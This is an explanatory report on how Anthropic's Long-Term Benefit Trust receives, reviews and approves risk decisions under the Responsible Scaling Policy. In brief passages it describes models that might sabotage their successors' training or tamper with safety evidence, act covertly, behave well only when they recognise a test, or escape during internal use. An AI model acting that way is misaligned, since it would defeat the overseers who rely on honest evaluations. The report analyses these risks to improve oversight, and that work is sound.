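# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on Responsible Scaling Policy decisions

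## What are Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its Responsible Scaling Policy?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outside trustees that elects, and can remove, a majority of the directors of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic set it up in 2023 so that people with no financial stake in the company would help choose its board. The Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023, is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company uses it to look for dangerous capabilities, decide what to do about them, and judge whether a model is safe enough to develop or release. Under the policy, Anthropic sends the trustees its risk assessments and gives them a few powers over the process.

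Anthropic created both arrangements while it was a private company. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

### What a board does, and for whom

Stockholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which chooses the chief executive and oversees the senior managers, who hire everyone else. When Anthropic explained the trust to the public in 2023, it pointed out that this arrangement ties directors firmly to the stockholders, who can vote them out or sue them for neglecting their duties. Companies also often pay directors in shares, so directors gain when stockholders do. Someone harmed by a company's product may have a claim against the company, but has no vote on who directs it.

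The law is similar in Delaware, where Anthropic and most large American companies are incorporated. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only as far as this advances the stockholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. So a board can spend money on safety because accidents are bad for business, but it has a much weaker legal justification for knowingly giving up profit to benefit the public.

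A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that names at least one public benefit in its certificate of incorporation (the charter, its public founding document). The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2026) requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

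The two sets of duties differ most clearly when a company is sold. Directors who put an ordinary Delaware company up for sale generally have to seek the highest price they can reasonably get. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter as the example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, Gadinis said, refusing his offer would have breached their duty because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more discretion. In 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery held that they need not pursue the highest price to the exclusion of the public benefit and of other people affected, according to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). The law firm Weil calls the case, *Drakes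 Landing v. Tilden Park*, one of first impression, meaning that no court had settled the question before. Case law on these directors' duties remains scarce.

The form has a gap, though, because the public cannot enforce the balancing. In 2023 Anthropic described the balancing as something the law *permits*, but the statute makes it a duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, also describes it as a duty. Under the Delaware Code, however, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. If a board neglected the public in favour of profit, it would therefore answer only to stockholders, who would probably have gained from the neglect.

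There is also little experience with public benefit corporations as large as Anthropic. ABC News noted that the publicly traded ones, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes when the public benefit gets costly.

### Why Anthropic added a trust

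Anthropic's argument for going further was based on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who took no part in a transaction, such as the harm from pollution. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the public cannot, and the larger the externalities, the less Anthropic expected ordinary corporate governance to serve the public's interests. It thought that AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology, from national security risks to economic disruption, and that the law had not yet adapted. The public benefit form allowed Anthropic's directors to weigh these effects but gave them little incentive to do so, because nobody with power over their seats was responsible for representing the public's interests.

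Anthropic's remedy was to create what it calls "a different kind of stockholder". It issued a special class of shares, the Class T stock, to the trust alone. These shares carry no right to profits, but they let the trust elect and remove certain directors, at first one and eventually a majority. The theory is that directors who owe their seats to the trustees have a reason to care what the trustees think, and that the trustees have no shares whose price might sway them.

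Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into the documents for its first big investment round in 2021. The committee would not have elected a director until 2023, so the company used the time before then to have lawyers find and fix flaws in the design. Three of those lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, later described the result in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They write as the company's outside counsel, which makes their account reliable on how the Trust works, but less so on whether its design is good.

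The Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, as when they hold a parent's savings for the children, and those people can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust has an aim instead of beneficiaries. Delaware accepts such trusts, and the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) allows a person appointed by the trust's terms to enforce the trust. Anthropic's trust has the same aim as the company, and its trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic responsibly balances profit against its mission and the interests of the people it affects.

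According to Morley and colleagues' description of the Trust Agreement, the private document that governs the trust, the company can hold the trustees to that aim, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The lawyers mention no one who would act for the public. The public benefit corporation beneath the trust has the same gap. The structure relies far more on choosing trustees who will take the purpose seriously than on anyone's ability to make them do so.

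Anthropic planned for five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The board chose the first group after a year-long search:

- Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who took the chair
- Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation
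- Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, a charity that hosts projects in the effective altruism movement

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

Anthropic expected the trustees to deal with extreme events and long-range questions. It did not expect them to intervene in daily decisions or commercial strategy, where it thought profit and public benefit mostly align. One of its examples was making sure that the company's leaders have reason to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks when they are tempted to be first to market. The Responsible Scaling Policy has a very similar purpose.

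Anthropic's later descriptions of the trust's job differ in strength. When it announced in July 2026 that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined the trust, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". When it announced another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, it described the job as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership. Advice that executives can ignore is much weaker than a check. Anthropic has also said from the start that the trust is an experiment it was not ready to recommend to others. For that reason, it let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

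### The policy in outline

The Responsible Scaling Policy is older than most rules of its kind. Anthropic issued the first version on September 19, 2023, and had issued nine by July 2026, five of them that year. Most of the revisions were small, but the version of February 24, 2026 was a complete rewrite that changed the company's commitments.

Anthropic's original policy defined levels of capability and the protections a model at each level would need, which it called AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by restating the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk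 acceptable.

The rewrite dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, gives the reasons. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every frontier developer. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay under some conditions. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as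 needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Even if the argument about competitors is sound, the policy it supports is harder to oversee. An outsider can get a fairly clear answer about whether a required safeguard is in place, even if its adequacy is open to argument. The present policy has the company explain in periodic Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and informed people can differ widely on that. Because the rules settle less in advance, more depends on who makes the judgement.

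"Catastrophic" here covers only the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic sets out four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists otherwise needed to design a *new* weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

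Another threshold covers sabotage by the models themselves. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, if those systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks that in the near term this applies mostly inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The last threshold covers automated research. Anthropic would treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress had doubled, plausibly in part because of automated research. Other harms, such as everyday misuse, fall under separate company policies.

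### Who decides

"Voluntary" means that Anthropic wrote these rules, can rewrite them and applies them to itself. GovAI notes that frameworks like this one helped shape frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from the policy or go beyond it.

Specialists at Anthropic assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Anthropic's policy, they make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment.

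The Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member who carries out the policy. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it where it is unclear, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, and receives employees' reports of possible breaches. Staff can take a report to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and a report about the officer's own conduct must reach at least one board member. Even with these precautions, the same person helps write the policy, interprets it and approves decisions under it.

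The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is no more detached. He runs a business that earns its money from the models whose risks he is judging, and he sits on the board that oversees him. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and another of its founders, chairs that board, according to the S-1. None of this implies bad faith, but executives who care deeply about safety can still talk themselves into a release when a competitor is about to launch, and the people best placed to notice often have the most reason to overlook it. The trustees hold no shares and do not work for the company, but they usually receive a Risk Report only after the two executives have approved it, which raises the question of what an outside body in that position can add.

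## What must Anthropic tell the trustees about its models' risks?

Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic must send the trustees every Risk Report, brief them regularly on the work behind the reports, and share its safety goals with them. These rules give the five trustees, all outsiders, a lot of information, but rarely guarantee that they hear about a decision before it is final. Reports of suspected breaches of the policy go to the board instead of the trustees.

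### How a Risk Report reaches the trust

Before sending a draft Risk Report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for approval, Anthropic must collect internal feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. The company will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments too. Once the two executives have approved the report, they must "promptly" send the board and the trust their decision, the report and the internal feedback, though the policy doesn't say within how many days.

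The internal feedback on a risk report may be more useful to a trustee than the report itself, because it shows where Anthropic's own staff thought the company's case was weak. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes written feedback of this kind in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. When METR reviewed that part of the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic showed it a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version. METR still had more than two dozen questions, which the company answered.

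The wording of this step has become slightly weaker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required "separate internal reviewers" to supply the feedback. The current text only requires Anthropic to seek internal feedback, which could come from people close to the work. Version 2.2 also had the executives pass on any feedback from outside experts, but the only feedback on the current list of what the trustees receive is internal.

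Anthropic usually gives the trustees the report for their information. It needs their approval of the report only when a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by a marginal risk analysis, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

### What a Risk Report must contain

Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It published the first in February 2026 and the second on August 14. The second is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

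For each model it covers, Anthropic must describe the threats it considered, the evidence about the model's capabilities and behavior, and the protections in place. It must also estimate the remaining risk, say whether the model has crossed any of the policy's thresholds, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution looks small beside that of competitors' models. If Anthropic relies partly on that comparison, it must also describe how its capabilities and protections compare with competitors', how much the comparison mattered, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

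In each report, Anthropic must also disclose important cases where its protections differed from those it described last time, as well as safety goals that it changed or missed. It must discuss whether its decisions to use certain new models inside the company between reports still look reasonable. Trustees can then compare what the company said it would do with what it did. The August report included an example that The Next Web covered under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These filters are meant to stop the models from helping people make biological weapons.

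The reports cover every publicly released model and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than models in earlier reports. This includes, at a minimum, any model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The August report therefore discussed an unreleased system called Model 2, which SiliconANGLE describes as more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

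Anthropic has narrowed this rule since February, however. Under version 3.0, an internal model could also qualify for inclusion in a report because of its chemical or biological weapons risks. Under version 3.4, those risks alone are no longer enough. The change is partly reasonable, because the public cannot misuse a model it has no access to. But a thief or a malicious employee could still misuse it, and the trustees would have to learn about such a model some other way.

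### Before or after the decision

The trustees have received risk information under every version of the policy, but on different terms.

| Version | What the trustees receive | When they receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities; quarterly reports on how well Anthropic was carrying out the policy | Test results "promptly", with no rule that Anthropic wait before acting |
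| 2.2 (May 2025) | Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, with internal and outside feedback | After the executives decide, but before Anthropic goes ahead |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Risk Reports, the executives' decisions and internal feedback; safety goals | Promptly after the executives approve the report |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, plus regular briefings | The same for reports; no fixed interval for briefings |

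In the first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to sharing test results with the board and the trust to keep both informed of changes in the company's "risk profile". It planned to test models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods as well as more computing power. Some tests would happen during training, so the trustees could have seen the results long before a release if Anthropic shared them promptly. But nothing required Anthropic to delay a release until the trustees had received them.

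Only Version 2 required notice before the company went ahead. It introduced two documents, the Capability Report and the Safeguards Report. Anthropic used the first to argue that a model was still far enough below the danger thresholds for existing protections to be adequate. To do so, it had to identify the likely ways of causing harm, test for the necessary skills, show that its testers had got as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could, and forecast how far further training might raise the results. If it could not make the case, it had to treat the model as over the threshold and strengthen its protections. It then used the Safeguards Report to argue that the new protections met the required standard.

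The same two executives had the final word on both documents. If they decided to proceed, Anthropic required them to share the decision and the report with the board and the trust "before moving forward". Anthropic set no minimum notice, so they could have sent the report an hour before launch and still complied. The trustees had no power to block the launch, but they would have had some time, however short, to ask questions, object, or call a director.

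Anthropic had to do the full assessment for a Capability Report only when a model was notably more capable than the last one to go through it. This meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements after initial training. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment. If the executives approved temporary protections while the permanent ones were unfinished, they had to share that plan with the trust too, but not necessarily in advance.

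Version 3.0 removed the guarantee of notice before action. The switch from Capability Reports to Risk Reports matters more than the change in wording. A Capability Report dealt with a particular model when Anthropic was deciding what to do with it. A Risk Report comes out on a schedule and mostly covers models that customers are already using, so even if the trustees received it immediately, they would mostly be reading about past releases. The executives may also use a Risk Report to decide on plans for future development or deployment. The trustees can comment on those plans before Anthropic carries them out, but the company doesn't have to wait for them except in cases that need their approval.

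How much the delay matters depends on the danger. If customers use a model through Anthropic's own service, the company can tighten the model's filters or withdraw it, and version 2.2 of the policy had a procedure for withdrawal. A trustee who objects a month late could still prevent later misuse. Other dangers begin earlier because they arise from merely possessing a powerful model, which could be stolen or escape during internal use. The first version of the policy called these "containment risks". A late report cannot undo a theft or an escape, though it might change how the company handles the next model.

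The rewrite did improve the decision process, because executives now have feedback on a report when they decide. Under version 2.2, Anthropic generally gathered feedback to improve its later assessments, and expected to gather it before the decision only when the stakes were high. The trustees therefore receive a report that has been through more criticism, but they receive it later.

### Briefings and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

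Since version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, of April 29, 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the trust regularly on plans and developments related to the Risk Reports, including model training, capability tests, protections and risk analyses. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public change log that the new version "formalizes" this requirement, which suggests that some briefings were already taking place.

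Anthropic's duty to brief the trustees regularly covers plans and training, so it gives them their best chance under the current policy of hearing about a model before its release. (The company's charter separately requires advance notice to the trust of certain actions.) But "regularly" could mean every week or twice a year. The policy does not require a briefing before each major release, and it does not specify who speaks to the trustees or whether they get any documents. The briefings could more than make up for the notice that the trustees lost in February, but Anthropic could also meet its duty by showing them a few slides after a launch.

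The trustees, the board, and full-time employees also receive the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out Anthropic's goals for security, alignment (getting models to behave as intended), safeguards against misuse, and public policy. The public gets a redacted version. Anthropic describes the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. It says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it has failed to meet them.

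One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, by January 1, 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people for finding such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on October 6, 2026, with an automated system that it compared against bounties run between April and September.

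A target like that is useful to an overseer because its date and test are fixed in advance. A trustee can ask in January whether Anthropic met it, without being an expert in biology or machine learning. Anthropic still chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them, so the Roadmap is better for noticing delays than for judging whether the goals were right.

### Models released between reports

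Risk Reports lag behind Anthropic's releases. The company announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, according to its *Announcements*. The latest Risk Report described risks as of July 15, almost four months earlier.

Part of that gap comes from a rule Anthropic added in version 3.4. A Risk Report now describes the company as it stood on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, and the August report used all 30 days. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Anthropic says staff can be more thorough if they don't have to work in last-minute changes, which is reasonable for a document this long. But with up to six months between reports, the rule means that an event on July 16 might not appear in a Risk Report until mid-February, seven months later.

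Anthropic must fill part of the gap with analyses of individual models. It must publish one when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days to publish one. These analyses are narrower than a Risk Report, and Anthropic may simply explain how the new model changes what it wrote before.

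The trigger has also become harder to reach. Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new model with those in the latest Risk Report. It now compares the model with any whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. Suppose Anthropic releases three models, each slightly more capable than the last, and analyses the risks of the first two in their system cards. The third might be much more capable than any model in the latest Risk Report and still not require an analysis, because it is only slightly more capable than the second.

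The trustees can read whatever Anthropic publishes, as anyone can, but Anthropic's process sends them the executives' decision and the internal feedback only for Risk Reports. For a model released between Risk Reports, they have no stated right to see staff criticism of the analysis. They would have to know there was criticism and ask about it at a briefing.

### Relying on management's account

Almost everything the trustees receive comes from the people whose judgement they are supposed to check. GovAI thinks the Risk Reports and the Roadmap make Anthropic more transparent, but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

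The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the limits of its own argument. These limits include the possibility that the models are better at acting covertly, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

Even a candid report can be hard for an outsider to check. For automated research, one of the policy's criteria is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported in August that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that its clearest tests no longer registered improvements. A trustee who doubted the conclusion would therefore have to dispute the staff's estimate without a simple score to check it against.

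Trustees need to know how risk thresholds are defined as much as they need the risk estimates. The August report concluded that Anthropic's models might give significant help to the relevant attackers but did not meet the threshold for novel weapons. In May, the company had changed that threshold from models that could "significantly help" such attackers to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The new wording sets a higher bar for the model's help, but it also counts weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, while the old threshold required far greater damage. It is therefore hard to tell whether the models would have met the old threshold. The report lists the change, and Anthropic has to consult the trust before it alters the policy. But a trustee who read only that the models were below the threshold would have missed the most important point, that the threshold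 had changed.

Anthropic's employees are another safeguard against a misleading report, since they know things that a trustee does not. Under version 3.0, Anthropic gave the unredacted report to all staff with regular security clearance. Under version 3.4, it guarantees that report to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the information is too sensitive to share across a growing company. Two hundred people could still spot a serious omission, but they would need a way to report it.

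### Suspected breaches of the policy

In 2023, the Responsible Scaling Policy required the Responsible Scaling Officer to report to the board and the trust every quarter, "explicitly noting any deficiencies in implementation", and to tell them sooner if something went substantially wrong.

Such a report might include lapses like those Anthropic found in its own review in October 2024. The company had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. That may well be right, but an outside body would want to judge the risk for itself.

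By version 2.2, this part of the policy no longer mentioned the trust, and it still does not. Anthropic now gives the board quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. It has no such duty to the trust. The policy also does not entitle the trustees to the findings of the outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year to check whether it has followed its procedures.

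Staff who suspect a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. The policy names recipients for these reports within the company and on its board, but no trustee. A separate noncompliance policy governs the details. AIWI, a group that works on AI whistleblowing, notes that the noncompliance policy covers only these suspected breaches and leaves other misconduct and violations of law to other internal policies.

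Anthropic published an updated version of that document on March 24, 2026. Its summary of the changes mentions more channels for reports and a way for employees to make informal inquiries, but no route to the trustees. The Responsible Scaling Policy promises to protect people from retaliation if they report breaches, but it does not make clear whether this would cover an engineer who skipped the official channels and wrote to a trustee. The trustees' most likely source for such news is therefore a director who has seen the quarterly update and chooses to tell them.

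## Which decisions under the policy need the trustees' approval?

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trustees must approve any Risk Report in which a marginal risk analysis, the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. They must also approve the choice of outside organisations to review Risk Reports. Anthropic can train a model, release it, use it inside the company or change its safeguards without the trustees' consent.

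### What each version gave the trustees

The trustees also have several weaker roles. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest and compares version 3.0 (February 24, 2026) with version 3.2, which followed nine weeks later. Versions 3.3 and 3.4 did not change these roles.

| What the trustees can do | Version 3.0 | Version 3.2 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Receive Risk Reports, the executives' decisions and safety goals | Yes | Yes, with regular briefings |
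| Give advice on changes to the policy | Yes | Yes |
| Request an external review of a Risk Report, or of parts of it | No | Yes |
| Judge whether the public version of a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" | Yes | Yes |
| Approve the choice of external reviewers | No, only consulted | Yes |
| Approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic gave the trustees the right to approve marginal-risk reports in the same policy rewrite that dropped its unconditional safety promise. The rewrite allowed Anthropic to argue that competitors were just as dangerous, so it also required two more bodies to agree whenever a report relied heavily on that argument. Some extra caution makes sense because every frontier developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them has a reason to stop.

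Version 3.2 of the policy lets the trustees call for an outside review. Anthropic must also now get their approval for reviewers, where before it only had to consult them. It still only has to consult the board about reviewers, so the trustees have more formal power than the directors on this one subject.

The trustees have no assigned part in Anthropic's most important remaining promises to delay. One applies if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors in automating AI research. Another applies if every competitor at that level can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it commits Anthropic to delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to be sure whether either condition holds. The trustees might be briefed on its judgement on this, but the company doesn't need their agreement.

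### One report, two routes

Suppose Anthropic has been selling a model called Model Z for two months and writes a Risk Report about it. Tests suggest that Model Z could help a small team make a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic's filters block most requests for this kind of help, but its testers have found ways around them. The company wants to keep selling the model and offer it to more customers.

In one version of the report, Anthropic argues that few people would get past the filters and that its monitoring would catch most of those who did, so the remaining risk of catastrophe is low. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and the expansion, then send the report and their decision to the board and the trust. A trustee who finds the argument weak can question the company, complain to a director, or persuade the other trustees to request an external review,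 but Anthropic can keep selling Model Z in the meantime.

In another version, Anthropic concedes from the same evidence that the remaining risk is high, but argues for going ahead because two competitors sell equally capable models with weaker filters. Anthropic says anyone blocked from using Model Z could use those instead, so withdrawing it would do little for public safety and would leave the company with less money for safety research. This time the executives' approval is not enough, and Anthropic requires the "explicit approval" of both the board and the trust. Either can refuse, and the trustees' silence doesn't count as consent.

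Model Z is equally dangerous in both versions, but the trustees get a vote only in the one where Anthropic admits to a serious danger and cites its competitors. If the company is confident that the danger is small, it doesn't need their approval, even if it is wrong.

It is less clear what effect a refusal would have. The trustees approve the report, although the requirement applies when marginal risk plays a major role in "a decision to move forward". The natural reading is that Anthropic could not go ahead based on a report the trustees had rejected. But Model Z is already on sale, and Anthropic has not said whether it would have to withdraw the model, cancel only the expansion, or just submit a better report.

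Another gap arises between Risk Reports. When Anthropic launches a much more capable model, it publishes a separate analysis that is not a Risk Report. As the policy is worded, the company could rely on competitors' risks in that analysis without asking the trustees. They would vote only if Anthropic made the same argument in its next Risk Report, perhaps months after the launch.

### Could Anthropic avoid the vote?

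Anthropic has not named anyone to decide when marginal risk plays a "major role". Because the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, the officer will probably decide whether the trustees vote, unless someone objects. The officer is also one of the two executives who could approve the report without the trustees if no vote is needed.

Anthropic must add a detailed comparison with competitors to its report if it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and it justifies going ahead "based partly" on marginal risk. It needs the trustees' approval only if the marginal-risk argument plays a "major" role, a word that leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Anthropic could therefore publish the full comparison, explain that it influenced the decision, and still not need the trustees' approval.

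The August 2026 report already mixed the two kinds of argument by covering both the absolute risk from Anthropic's models and their marginal risk, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted with approval. A sensible test for a mixed report would be to remove every comparison with competitors and ask whether Anthropic would still go ahead. If not, the comparisons were major. But the policy does not include this test or any other.

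Staff could therefore avoid the vote by how they word the report. Those writing the Model Z report might begin with the filters and the monitoring, call the remaining risk low, and present the competitors' models as further reassurance. They could do this without lying, just by resolving the doubtful points in their own favour, as people under commercial pressure often do.

In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR was criticising the argument and did not find that the risk was high. Still, a company can sincerely conclude that absolute risk is low from evidence that outside experts find too weak, and if Anthropic does so, the trustees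 have nothing to approve.

Anthropic's promise to acknowledge significant absolute risk makes this kind of drafting harder. So does sharing the unredacted report with employees, some of whom would know if the comparison with competitors had decided the matter in meetings. The trustees also receive the internal feedback, which might show that an employee had challenged the claim of low risk. They could then tell the company that the report needed their approval. If the Responsible Scaling Officer disagreed, the trustees would have to take the dispute to the board, because the policy gives them no way to settle it.

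Anthropic handled a similar problem with redactions better in the same document. It listed four parties, including the trust, that can each decide that a report meets the test. It could have given the trustees the same power to decide what counts as a "major role".

### When an outside review is compulsory

An external review gives the trustees a second opinion from people who understand the technology. Anthropic says it is working towards external review of all its Risk Reports, but calls the practice an experiment. The company must complete a full review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version has been significantly redacted. A model that crossed only the threshold for novel biological weapons would not require a review, even if Anthropic had heavily redacted the report.

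The trustees can decide on their own that a report is significantly redacted, as can the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive and the board. Anthropic counts a report as significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much important information that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The trustees can compare the report they received with the published one, and on the policy's plain wording no executive can overrule them. Since July, Anthropic has also had to disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason for it.

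However, the test covers only what Anthropic removes from a report, and some evidence may never have been in it. For its February review, METR used non-public material that Anthropic supplied in addition to the report. If Anthropic leaves sensitive evidence out of the internal version too, it has nothing to redact, but the public learns no more than if the evidence had been redacted.

Anthropic alone decides whether a model has crossed the automated research threshold. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, so that two years' progress happens in one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years' progress would therefore be a gain of 9 × 9, or about 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that.

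In version 3.4, Anthropic added that the overall rate of progress must rise. If progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI tools, and the tools keep it at its usual speed, they have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is weak evidence of that.

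The company's answer is now in some doubt. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended its S-1 on November 10, 2026, to say that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based that finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

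The difference matters to the trustees because it could decide whether a review is compulsory. Anthropic's duty to get external review applies to Risk Reports that cover "highly capable" models, which it defines as models it concludes have crossed the threshold. If the company has crossed it but no existing model has, someone reading the policy narrowly could argue that the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, needs no external review. Someone reading it more broadly could argue that the November finding should count, because Anthropic defined the threshold to include expected as well as observed progress. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so would probably choose between these readings.

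Outsiders may also disagree with the company about current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The same day, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That figure does not establish whether the threshold was crossed, because the policy compares progress with a period when AI contributed little to research, and AI was already contributing a year ago.

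Since April, the trustees have been able to request an external review, which Anthropic will then conduct regardless of the model's abilities or how little the company has redacted. They had not used this power for the August report when thezvi reviewed it, and he wrote that in their place he would at least use it next time.

The redaction test still has some use because a compulsory review must be a full one, and Anthropic must ask the reviewer to publish the findings. A review that the trustees request may cover only some sections and may be public or private, though Anthropic hasn't made clear who decides that. A private review could suit trustees who want frank advice on sensitive material, but it would put no public pressure on the company.

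### Who may review, and how quickly

Anthropic selects the reviewer, but the trustees can refuse its choices until it offers someone they trust. If Anthropic could pick a friendly reviewer without their approval, the trustees' right to request a review would mean much less.

Anthropic requires reviewers to have significant experience in testing AI models for dangerous abilities and to understand how such tests can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the work and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals and the people above them also may not have a family member, romantic partner or housemate at Anthropic.

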